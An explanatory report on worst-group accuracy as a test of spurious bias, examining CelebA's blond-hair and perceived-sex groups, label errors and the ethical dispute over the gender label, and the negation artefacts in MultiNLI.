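# Group accuracy gaps in CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert as tests of spurious bias

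## What worst-group accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "blond" or "not blond" to a photograph of a face. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They fit a model to many examples that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy, which is the share of new examples it labels correctly. A model can have high accuracy over a whole test set but low accuracy on part of it. If nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, a model can reduce its errors by treating a feminine face as evidence of blond hair. It will then label most photographs correctly but mislabel many blond men.

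Researchers test for this fault mostly on a few public datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, which correlates with perceived sex. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments, some of which are toxic and some of which mention an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". CheXpert contains chest X-rays, along with the patients' race and sex. Researchers rank training methods on these datasets by accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and they often describe higher worst-group accuracy as a gain in fairness.

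### Groups, and the scores computed from them

An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, such as perceived sex or the presence of a negation word. It is spurious if it is correlated with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and most of the literature, a group is one combination of a label and an attribute value. CelebA therefore has four groups (blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women), and MultiNLI, with three labels and two attribute values, has six. All the men, whatever their hair colour, form a demographic group. The two kinds of group are easy to confuse, and switching from one to the other can reverse the conclusion about who is worse off.

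Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result.

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group, and the group gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. Adjusted accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, so each group counts equally regardless of size.

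An example with the group shares of CelebA's training set shows how far these scores can diverge. The accuracies are illustrative.

| Group | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 44% | 96% |
| Men, not blond | 41% | 99% |
| Women, blond | 14.1% | 86% |
| Men, blond | 0.9% | 41% |

The average accuracy is 0.44 × 96 + 0.41 × 99 + 0.141 × 86 + 0.009 × 41, or about 95.3%. The worst-group accuracy is 41%, the group gap is 54 points and the adjusted accuracy is 80.5%. If a better method raises accuracy for blond men from 41% to 88% without changing the other groups, the average rises by 0.9% of 47 points, or 0.4 points. Anyone who looked only at the average would take that for noise. Adjusted accuracy rises to about 92%. Worst-group accuracy rises only to 86%, because blond women are now the worst group.

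The numbers in the worked example are close to real ones. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for an image model trained on CelebA with ERM. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group, reached 88.3% on the worst group when training was stopped after one pass through the data, but average accuracy fell to 91.8%. Better results on the rarest group would have raised the average, so accuracy on the larger groups must have fallen. The worked example doesn't include this drop, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't measure it.

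### Why the worst group is also the worst mixture

Taking the minimum accuracy over groups has a precise justification in the theory of distribution shift, the study of models used on data that differs from their training data. In a subpopulation shift, only the proportions of the groups change, while the examples within each group look the same as before. A hair-colour classifier trained on celebrities faces such a shift when it is applied to a crowd with many blond men, provided that those men resemble the blond men in the training photographs.

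Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$, and let $q_g$ be that group's share in some future population, where the shares are non-negative and add up to one. If nobody knows the future shares, a cautious developer can look for the model $\theta$ whose loss is smallest under the worst possible shares:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

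Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$. For a fixed model the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. It equals the largest term when the whole weight sits on the group with the highest loss. The worst mixture is therefore the worst single group, and the objective shortens to

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the largest group loss is one minus the worst-group accuracy. In the worked example, worst-group accuracy is 41%, so the model's expected accuracy in a new population will be at least 41%, whatever the proportions of the four groups. Average accuracy and adjusted accuracy are each the accuracy under one particular mixture of the groups, with observed shares for average accuracy and equal shares for adjusted accuracy.

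Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately consider only distributions that are mixtures of predefined groups, because guarding against every distribution near the training data can produce models optimized for implausible cases. Someone therefore has to name the spurious attribute in advance. A model can have high worst-group accuracy over groups defined by perceived sex and still rely on age or the lighting of the photograph.

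The guarantee also fails when the examples within a group change, and one experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of people in CelebA's minority group but kept the group labels the same. PDE, a competing method, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but lost about 34.7% of its score after the change.

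Giving rare groups more weight is not always equivalent to optimizing the worst-case objective. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights yields the same solution when a model's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but neural networks have no such guarantee. In a small counterexample with two data points, the worst-case solution has a maximum loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a maximum loss of 1.0.

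### Group accuracies as true positive and true negative rates

With two labels, the group accuracies are the true positive and true negative rates familiar from fairness research. If "blond" is the positive label, the accuracy on blond men is the share of them that the model labels blond, which is the true positive rate among men. The accuracy on men who are not blond is the true negative rate among men. The same holds for women, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four rates, two for men and two for women. With three labels, as in MultiNLI, each group accuracy is the recall for one label among examples with a given attribute value, such as the share of contradictions containing a negation word that the model classifies as contradictions.

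*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) builds a fairness criterion, equalised odds, from the same rates. A classifier satisfies it if its prediction is independent of the attribute once the true label is known. With two labels, this means both demographic groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate (one minus the true negative rate). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. It is meant for cases where the positive label is the desirable one, such as repaying a loan.

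Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the rates, whereas equalised odds compares the rates between groups. In the worked example, the true positive rate is 86% for women and 41% for men, a difference of 45 points, and the true negative rates differ by 3 points. After the improvement both differences are 2 or 3 points, so the two measures move together here. But a classifier that labels everyone "not blond" has a true positive rate of zero and a true negative rate of 100% for both men and women. It satisfies equalised odds perfectly, as Hardt and colleagues note of any constant prediction, yet its worst-group accuracy is zero.

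A high worst-group accuracy limits how much groups can differ. If it is 88%, every group's accuracy is between 88% and 100%, so no two groups can differ by more than 12 points. At 60%, they can differ by up to 40 points. A method can therefore raise a low worst-group accuracy by a fair amount and still widen the disparity between demographic groups if it helps the better-off group even more. Some papers avoid this problem by also reporting a measure of disparity. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure on CelebA, CivilComments and other data, and also reports the violation of equalised odds.

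### The link to minimax fairness

The fairness idea closest to worst-group accuracy is minimax fairness, which means choosing the model that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces the idea back at least to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged an arrangement by the position of those who have least.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives the main argument for minimizing the largest group error instead of equalizing error rates. If a model has the same error rate $e$ on every group, the minimax model's largest group error is by definition no greater than $e$. No group is therefore worse off than under equality, and some may be better off. Where the two solutions differ, equality comes only from adding unnecessary errors to some groups. The paper mentions models that predict which children are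 at risk of abuse at home. Most families in such data are disadvantaged, and making predictions worse for some of them to match the others helps nobody. The argument supports using a worst-case score, but it does not address the concern of someone who objects to the disparity itself, for example because one demographic group bears most of the wrongful accusations.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that with more than two groups, many models can share the lowest attainable worst-group error and still have very different errors on the remaining groups. The paper proposes minimising the second-highest error next, among the models that tie on the highest. The usual benchmark tables report only worst-group and average accuracy, without this tie-break.

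Whether worst-group accuracy measures minimax fairness depends on how the groups are defined. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Change is Hard* that the two objectives are identical when an attribute alone defines the groups. On most benchmarks, the label helps define them too. In the worked example, accuracy is 97.8% for men as a whole, because nearly all of them are not blond and the model is right about 99% of those, and 93.6% for women. Women are therefore worse off when groups are defined by gender alone, and a minimax method would try to raise their accuracy. Blond men have the lowest accuracy by a wide margin when groups are defined by both label and attribute.

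There are still strong reasons to split by label. As *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains for CivilComments, a model could have equal accuracy on two demographic groups while flagging harmless comments that mention one and letting through toxic comments that mention the other. Accuracy by identity alone would not detect this bias. Splitting by label also prevents a developer from getting a good score with a model that always predicts the negative label. That model has a false positive rate of zero for every group, but its true positive rate is also zero, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

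Worst-group accuracy, like equalised odds, depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the attribute and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious and show that they cannot distinguish between situations with different causes. A model could score low on blond men because it uses perceived sex as a shortcut, but also because blond hair is harder to recognise on men, perhaps because it is shorter, or because annotators labelled it less consistently.

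Koh and colleagues found such a case in records of New York police stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted who actually had a weapon performed worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so rarity could not be the reason. Training separate models on these groups did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing. In discussing CivilComments, they add that even equal rates across identities would not establish whether a classifier treats them equitably, since the data for each group may differ in noise and difficulty.

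### Waterbirds and the two benchmark suites

Papers on the four datasets very often report a fifth, Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made artificially. They cut photographs of birds out of their backgrounds and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. (In the table of group counts by Idrissi and colleagues both the two bird labels and the two backgrounds appear to have changed places, so that these 56 images stand there as landbirds on water.)

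Because Sagawa and colleagues controlled the pasting, they could put half of each type of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, which no one can do with collected data. This gives the rare groups enough images for a steadier estimate. The plain average over such a test set no longer describes the training population, so when they report an average, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Without this weighting, the reported average will be lower for any model that relies on the background.

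The designer of an artificial dataset can also set the strength of the correlation. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual version of Waterbirds with one in which every training bird is on its matching background. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 64.9% on the usual version and 46.4% on the fully correlated one. Another variant has corrected bird labels. Waterbirds is still in use. *SAGE* (September 2026) compares methods on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

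Two benchmark suites collect such datasets under common rules. WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions. It distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, in which the test data come from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. CivilComments is the only one of the ten that involves subpopulation shift alone. SubpopBench, by Yang and colleagues, covers only subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to evaluate twenty training methods on twelve datasets, including Waterbirds and all four datasets in this report.

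### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues also sort subpopulation shifts by cause. They regard an input $x$ as the product of core features, which carry the label itself (the colour of the hair), and an attribute $a$ (perceived sex). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

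The first factor is the legitimate evidence, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The second and third factors, which cause the problems, are the contributions of the attribute and of the label's overall frequency.

In a spurious correlation, an attribute is far more common among training examples with a certain label than among comparable training examples in general, but this no longer holds in use. The second factor then inflates the probability of that label whenever the attribute is present. In the worked example, 24% of women, 2% of men and 15% of everyone are blond, so the factor for "blond", ignoring the core features, is about 1.6 for a woman and 0.14 for a man. In attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much rarer than another within the same label in training, but equally common in use. The model is then less confident on examples with the rare value.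 Class imbalance is the same kind of disparity between labels, and it acts through the third factor, which favours the frequent label whatever the attribute. Attribute generalisation is the extreme case, in which an attribute value that appears in use has no training examples, so the model can succeed only through the core features.

One dataset can combine several kinds. Yang and colleagues classify the five datasets as follows. They measure the association between attribute and label with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

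| Dataset | Kinds of shift in SubpopBench | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 0.04 |
| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0.02 |
| CheXpert | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | below 0.001 |

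By this classification, CelebA is the only one of the four main datasets with a spurious correlation, although researchers use all four to test for reliance on spurious attributes. There is little doubt about CheXpert, where race and sex give almost no information about the label. MultiNLI is less clear because mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, and few sentence pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues' counts show that 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. A model could thoroughly learn to predict contradiction from negation words but rarely encounter a pair where it could use that shortcut.

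## CelebA: blond hair and perceived sex

Liu and colleagues released CelebA in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes, and other researchers later used it to test for spurious bias. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, about twenty per person, taken from the internet. Each photograph has 40 true-or-false labels, such as "eyeglasses", "smiling", "blond hair" and "male". Little is public about how the labels were made. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original paper credits "a professional labeling company" but gives no labelling procedure or estimate of accuracy. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adults.

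CelebA's "male" label records how someone classified a face from its appearance, not the person's biological sex or own gender, as Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. CelebA's documentation doesn't explain how annotators settled ambiguous cases. Most benchmark papers call the attribute gender, but "perceived sex" is more accurate.

### From 40 labels to four groups

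Sagawa and colleagues built the test from two of CelebA's 40 labels, with blond hair as the label to predict and "male" as the spurious attribute. They kept CelebA's official training, validation and test split. They call everyone without blond hair "dark", which isn't quite right. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the training images include 6,896 labelled grey-haired and 3,713 labelled bald, most of them men.

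*ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training images, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. In the test images, the figures are 20.2% and 2.3%. They differ partly because the official split keeps all photographs of the same person together.

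*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) notes that about 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women. The people who are not blond are split almost evenly, with slightly more women than men, so *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) is wrong to describe most non-blond images as male. Labelling every man "not blond" would be correct for 98% of the men, but labelling every woman "blond" would be wrong for three women in four. CelebA therefore has only one rare group, blond men, whereas Waterbirds has a rare group for each type of bird.

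The training images contain 3.1 non-blond women for every blond woman and 48 non-blond men for every blond man, so a model that learns these frequencies will need stronger evidence of blond hair from a man than from a woman. Suppose a photograph shows hair of an ambiguous shade that is ten times as common among blond people as among others, whatever their sex. By Bayes' theorem, a woman with this hair is probably blond, because 10 is more than 3.1, and a man with it probably isn't, because 10 is less than 48. Deciding this way gives the best average accuracy on celebrities like these, so ERM is working as intended when it produces such a model. The result is bad only for someone who cares about accuracy on blond men as much as on the larger groups, or who expects blond men to be more common than they are in the training data.

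Blond men make up 0.9% of the images in each of CelebA's three splits. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports that accuracy is typically lowest for this group. A method's headline score, its worst-group accuracy, is therefore usually its accuracy on 180 test photographs, some of which may show the same man. Each photograph changes the score by 0.56 percentage points. Developers who tune a method by worst-group accuracy rely on another 182 photographs in the validation split.

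Some papers train on a different version of the data. *HSFM* (2026) follows earlier work in discarding most of the non-blond training images, so that blond and non-blond people are equally common. This leaves 65% of the women and 10% of the men blond, so predicting that a woman is blond becomes a useful shortcut too. The validation and test images stay the same, so one table can include results from both versions even though the training data had different correlations.

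### Errors in the labels

Researchers have checked the two labels in several ways. Wu and colleagues asked two people to label 1,000 random CelebA images independently, which gives an idea of how far annotators can agree. They also compared CelebA's labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three evaluators checked 50 images with a given label and 50 without it.

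| Check | Blond hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which two annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | 101 | 23 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels, out of 5,068 | 112 | 12 |
| CelebA labels that evaluators confirmed, out of 100 images | 94% | 100% |

Perceived sex is one of the most consistent labels in CelebA, but blond hair is less consistent. Only about 15% of the images have the blond label, so disagreement on 10% of a random sample is high. The duplicates make the labels look more accurate than they are, because two copies with the same wrong label count as agreement. *MAAD-Face* describes its figures as only indicators, since they rest on few images and three people's opinions.

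Wu and colleagues also estimated error rates directly, by having two people agree on the correct value for each image. They found that the label was wrong for 21 of 500 images labelled male (4.2%), but for only one of 563 labelled not male. The *MAAD-Face* evaluators found no such errors among 50 images. That would happen about 12% of the time if the true rate were 4.2%, so the two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues did not estimate an error rate for blond hair, because they checked only labels on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time.

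Label errors of a few per cent hardly matter in a group of several thousand images, but mislabelled images from the larger groups could make up a sizeable part of the 180 test images labelled as blond men. If 4.2% of the 7,715 test images labelled male show women, that is about 324 women. If they are blond as often as the other women in the test set, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" are women. Even an error rate of 1% would put about 16 women in the group. Errors in hair colour could have a similar effect. If annotators had marked one in 200 non-blond men as blond, about 38 of the 180 would be there by mistake. These figures assume that errors are spread evenly, which may well be false, and neither Wu and colleagues nor *MAAD-Face* splits the errors in hair colour by sex. Looking through the 180 photographs would show how many are mislabelled.

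The two errors have opposite effects on the score. A blond woman labelled male is easy for a model that relies on perceived sex, so her photograph raises the accuracy on "blond men" and hides some of the bias. A brown-haired man labelled blond lowers the score of a model that classifies his hair correctly. If a tenth of the group were such men, a perfect model would score 90%, barely more than the 88.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO. Label errors may therefore explain some of the remaining gap, and a method that gains another point or two could be learning the annotators' mistakes.

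Label errors also affect training. A method that gives blond men as much total weight as non-blond men has to count each blond man 48 times as heavily, including any image mislabeled into the group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is one of the papers that treat spurious correlations and label errors together.

Error estimates for the whole dataset are worse but less relevant to this test. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that a third or more of the images have at least one wrong label, and concludes that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification. Thyagarajan et al. (2023), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, used an automated method to estimate that over 30,000 images, about 15%, have incorrect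 tags. Both figures count errors in any of the 40 labels, some of which are very vague. For example, Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on "pointy nose" for 490 of 1,000 images, about as often as if they had answered at random.

### The dispute over the gender label

Better labelling would not satisfy every critic. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, write that it is their "firm view that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking". They argue that linking hair colour to a binary gender assigned by an outsider, as the test does, reinforces views about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. High agreement between annotators does not answer this objection, because annotators can agree about someone's gender and still be wrong.

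Their objection is ethical and does not depend on how well the benchmark works. CelebA passes all three validity tests in the same paper, which check whether ordinary training fails on some groups, whether methods get different scores, and whether results agree across similar benchmarks. They also measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation by comparing an ordinary model with one trained on reweighted groups. CelebA has the highest value of their image datasets.

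Park and He use CelebA but call its two categories "female-perceived" and "male-perceived", and they limit their conclusions to patterns in these judgements by others. This avoids claims about anyone's identity but keeps the binary division that Bell and colleagues object to.

Another option is to define the groups by something visible, such as lipstick. The model's input is an image showing make-up, beards and hairstyles, without the "male" label, and Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between "male" and "wearing lipstick". Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO with lipstick in place of sex, plus four unrelated attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used the "male" label and 37.8% with ERM. Most of the gain was possible without the disputed label in training, though Sagawa and colleagues still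 needed it to compute the score. Lipstick would not be an ideal replacement, because Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on it for 133 of 1,000 images, nearly six times as often as on sex.

The reasons for keeping CelebA are mostly practical. It is large, consists of real photographs, and is free for non-commercial research, as *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) mentions. A long record of earlier results also makes new methods easy to compare. For example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their method in *ProME* with published CelebA scores. On a new dataset, they would have had to rerun every competing method. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* uses CelebA as the simple case with one spurious attribute, alongside a harder dataset of cars with two. These are good reasons for a researcher who needs a comparison, but they do not address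 the harm that Bell and colleagues describe.

CelebA is still in standard use. *HSFM*, from March 2026, calls it "a standard benchmark", and an October paper on optimal transport reweighting lists it as one of "four widely used benchmarks". *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses the same four groups. *SwordBench* instead makes "male" the label to predict.

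Several of the 2026 papers also use CelebA to test vision-language models, a different kind of model from the one Sagawa and colleagues adapted it for. These models match images with text and can classify hair colour without any training on CelebA. When they do, the 1,387 blond men in the training set do not affect the result, and only the 180 in the test set matter. If such a model does badly on blond men, the cause must be in its own training data or in the photographs.

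### What a hair-colour error stands for

Higher accuracy on blond men is not in itself a gain in fairness for anyone. Being labelled blond brings no benefit, so a blond man loses nothing of consequence when a model fails to recognise his hair as blond, and the case for equal opportunity doesn't apply. Blond men are also not a disadvantaged demographic group. In the worked example, predictions were more accurate for men as a whole than for women.

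CelebA relates to fairness by analogy. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the test as a case of models that learn spurious associations between a label and demographic information. A system that screened job applicants would do harm if it used perceived sex in place of evidence about the individual. CelebA can help researchers find training methods that make this less likely, at least where the attribute is known and the correct answer is visible in the image. The analogy is weaker where the labels come from biased decisions, as may be the case in the police records that Koh and colleagues studied.

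It is also unclear whether perceived sex is spurious here. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) lists blond hair among CelebA's "gender-independent" attributes, although the label is twelve times as common among women. That makes sense if "gender-independent" means that the same hair counts as blond on either sex, not that blond hair is equally common in both. But nobody knows whether CelebA's annotators applied one standard. If they required lighter hair to call a man blond, a model that did the same would be predicting the labels correctly. Short hair is also hard to rule out as the cause of errors on blond men, because CelebA has no label for hair length. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) treats hair length as strongly correlated with sex in the dataset.

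Predicting a label that affects people more than blond hair does would make the test more relevant to fairness, but such labels tend to be less trustworthy. *Through a fair looking-glass* uses CelebA's "attractive" label as the target and sex as the protected attribute. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about attractiveness for 377 of 1,000 images. Park and He found that annotators gave the label to women more often overall, but that features associated with ageing and masculinity lowered a woman's odds of receiving it far more than a man's. A model that predicted these labels accurately for all four groups would reproduce that double standard.

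## MultiNLI: negation words left by annotators

In MultiNLI, the attribute is the presence of certain words, not a characteristic of any person. The task is natural language inference. The first sentence of each pair is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis. The hypothesis is an entailment if it must be true whenever the premise is true, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example of each label for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

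| Label | Hypothesis (slightly reworded) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The loading dock has at least three people on it. |
| Neutral | The woman sells her sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Contradiction | The woman is not accepting money for the sticks. |

The example comes from SNLI, an earlier dataset whose creators collected it in much the same way.

### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

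Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took MultiNLI's premises from ten kinds of existing text, including government reports, travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, unlike the classes in CelebA.

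A worker who has to write many false sentences can save time by denying the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a premise about a boy in a large pool leads to the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". In that paper's data, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. Workers often wrote entailments by making the premise vaguer, as in "at least three people", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose, as in "to help provide for her family".

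Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. To measure them, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing, but its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. On MultiNLI genres absent from the training set, its accuracy was still 52.3%.

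They then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 87.6% on MultiNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But artefacts may not explain the whole gap, because some easy pairs test real knowledge in a simple form, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The artefacts also don't make any label wrong. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict its premise, but such sentences are too common among the contradictions.

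### Four words and six groups

Sagawa and colleagues turned this finding into a test of worst-group accuracy. A pair has the attribute if its hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", four words that Gururangan and colleagues had found to be strong signs of contradiction. The premise doesn't count. With three labels, this gives six groups, for which Idrissi and colleagues list the training counts:

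| Label | No listed word | Listed word | Share with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 2.9% |
| All | 191,504 | 14,671 | 7.1% |

Although 76% of the pairs with a listed word are contradictions, so few pairs have one that the shortcut adds little accuracy. A program that labeled pairs with a listed word "contradiction" and all others "entailment" would be right on 38.1% of the training pairs, compared with 33.4% for a program that always chose "entailment". The gain of 4.7 points is about a quarter of the 18.5 points by which the hypothesis-only classifier beat the most common label on MultiNLI. Most of that classifier's advantage must therefore come from other words, so a model could stop using these four as a shortcut and still rely on the rest.

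Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7% for a language model trained with ERM. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group is usually neutral pairs with a listed negation word, although entailments with such a word are rarer. A model that treated these words as proof of contradiction would score zero on both groups. The ERM model evidently gives the words some weight but usually uses the rest of the pair as well.

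The list leaves out the most common forms of negation, "not" and "n't". Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs, and three of the hypotheses contain a negation, but only "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all" has a listed word. The benchmark would count "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", also a contradiction, as having no negation. Mistakes a model made by relying on "didn't" would therefore fall in the groups without a listed word, among many thousands of other pairs. Idrissi and colleagues call the list limited and say they kept it to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

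### A split made for the benchmark

The benchmark uses its own split of MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues released 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs, but kept the test labels private and scored submissions through an online competition, so Sagawa and colleagues could not get test accuracies for separate groups. They combined the official training and development sets, removed pairs without an agreed label, and randomly split the rest into training (50%), validation (20%) and test (30%) sets.

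The sizes fit this account. Yang and colleagues list parts of 206,175, 82,462 and 123,712 pairs, which add up to 412,349, or 353 fewer than the two official sets together. About 1.8% of the pairs that Williams and colleagues had checked have no agreed label, and the same share of the 20,000 development pairs is about 360.

The new split makes accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure. At the training set's proportions, its test set should contain roughly 900 entailments with a listed word, compared with about 150 in the official development set. But the new split loses two safeguards. The official training set covers only five of the ten kinds of text, so half of the official test pairs come from kinds absent from training, while the reshuffled sets mix all ten. The official sets also share no premises. Most premises have three hypotheses, so if Sagawa and colleagues shuffled the pairs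 individually, about three quarters of the test pairs have a premise that also appears in training. Scores on this benchmark are therefore not comparable with scores on the official test sets.

Most of the benchmark's test labels are also less certain than those in the official test sets, because about 95% of its test pairs come from the official training set, where each pair has only its writer's label. In the official development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority agreed with the writer's label in 92.6% of cases. If the same rate holds for the training pairs, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score about 93% on average. Williams and colleagues report the rate for the dataset as a whole, so the ceiling for the small groups could be higher or lower.

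### Whether negation is spurious

The word "no" often changes whether one sentence contradicts another, whereas perceived sex in CelebA doesn't change the colour of anyone's hair. A model that ignored negation would fail at MultiNLI, so it is doubtful that negation is a spurious attribute at all.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, answer with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let $x$ be a word in an example with label $y$, and let $w$ be the rest of the text. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced $x$:

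$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{X \neq x} \neq y \mid X = x,\; W = w,\; Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting $x$ into an example with a different label would produce $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{X = x} = y \mid X \neq x,\; W = w,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

Necessity and sufficiency are both averaged over contexts. In one of the paper's examples, the premise describes a sum that grows over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because negation can also appear in a sentence that contradicts nothing. For example, a hypothesis that the bamboo seller is not selling her sticks "to help provide for her family" would still be neutral, because she may well have another reason.

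To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace words in 20 examples and then judged the new labels themselves. They estimated 0.8 for negation and 0 for an irrelevant punctuation mark. With so few examples the 0.8 is rough, but the contrast is clear. The value also depends on the task. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) examines a similar question and finds that removing the negation leaves the correct answer unchanged for 97.7% of the negations in QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers.

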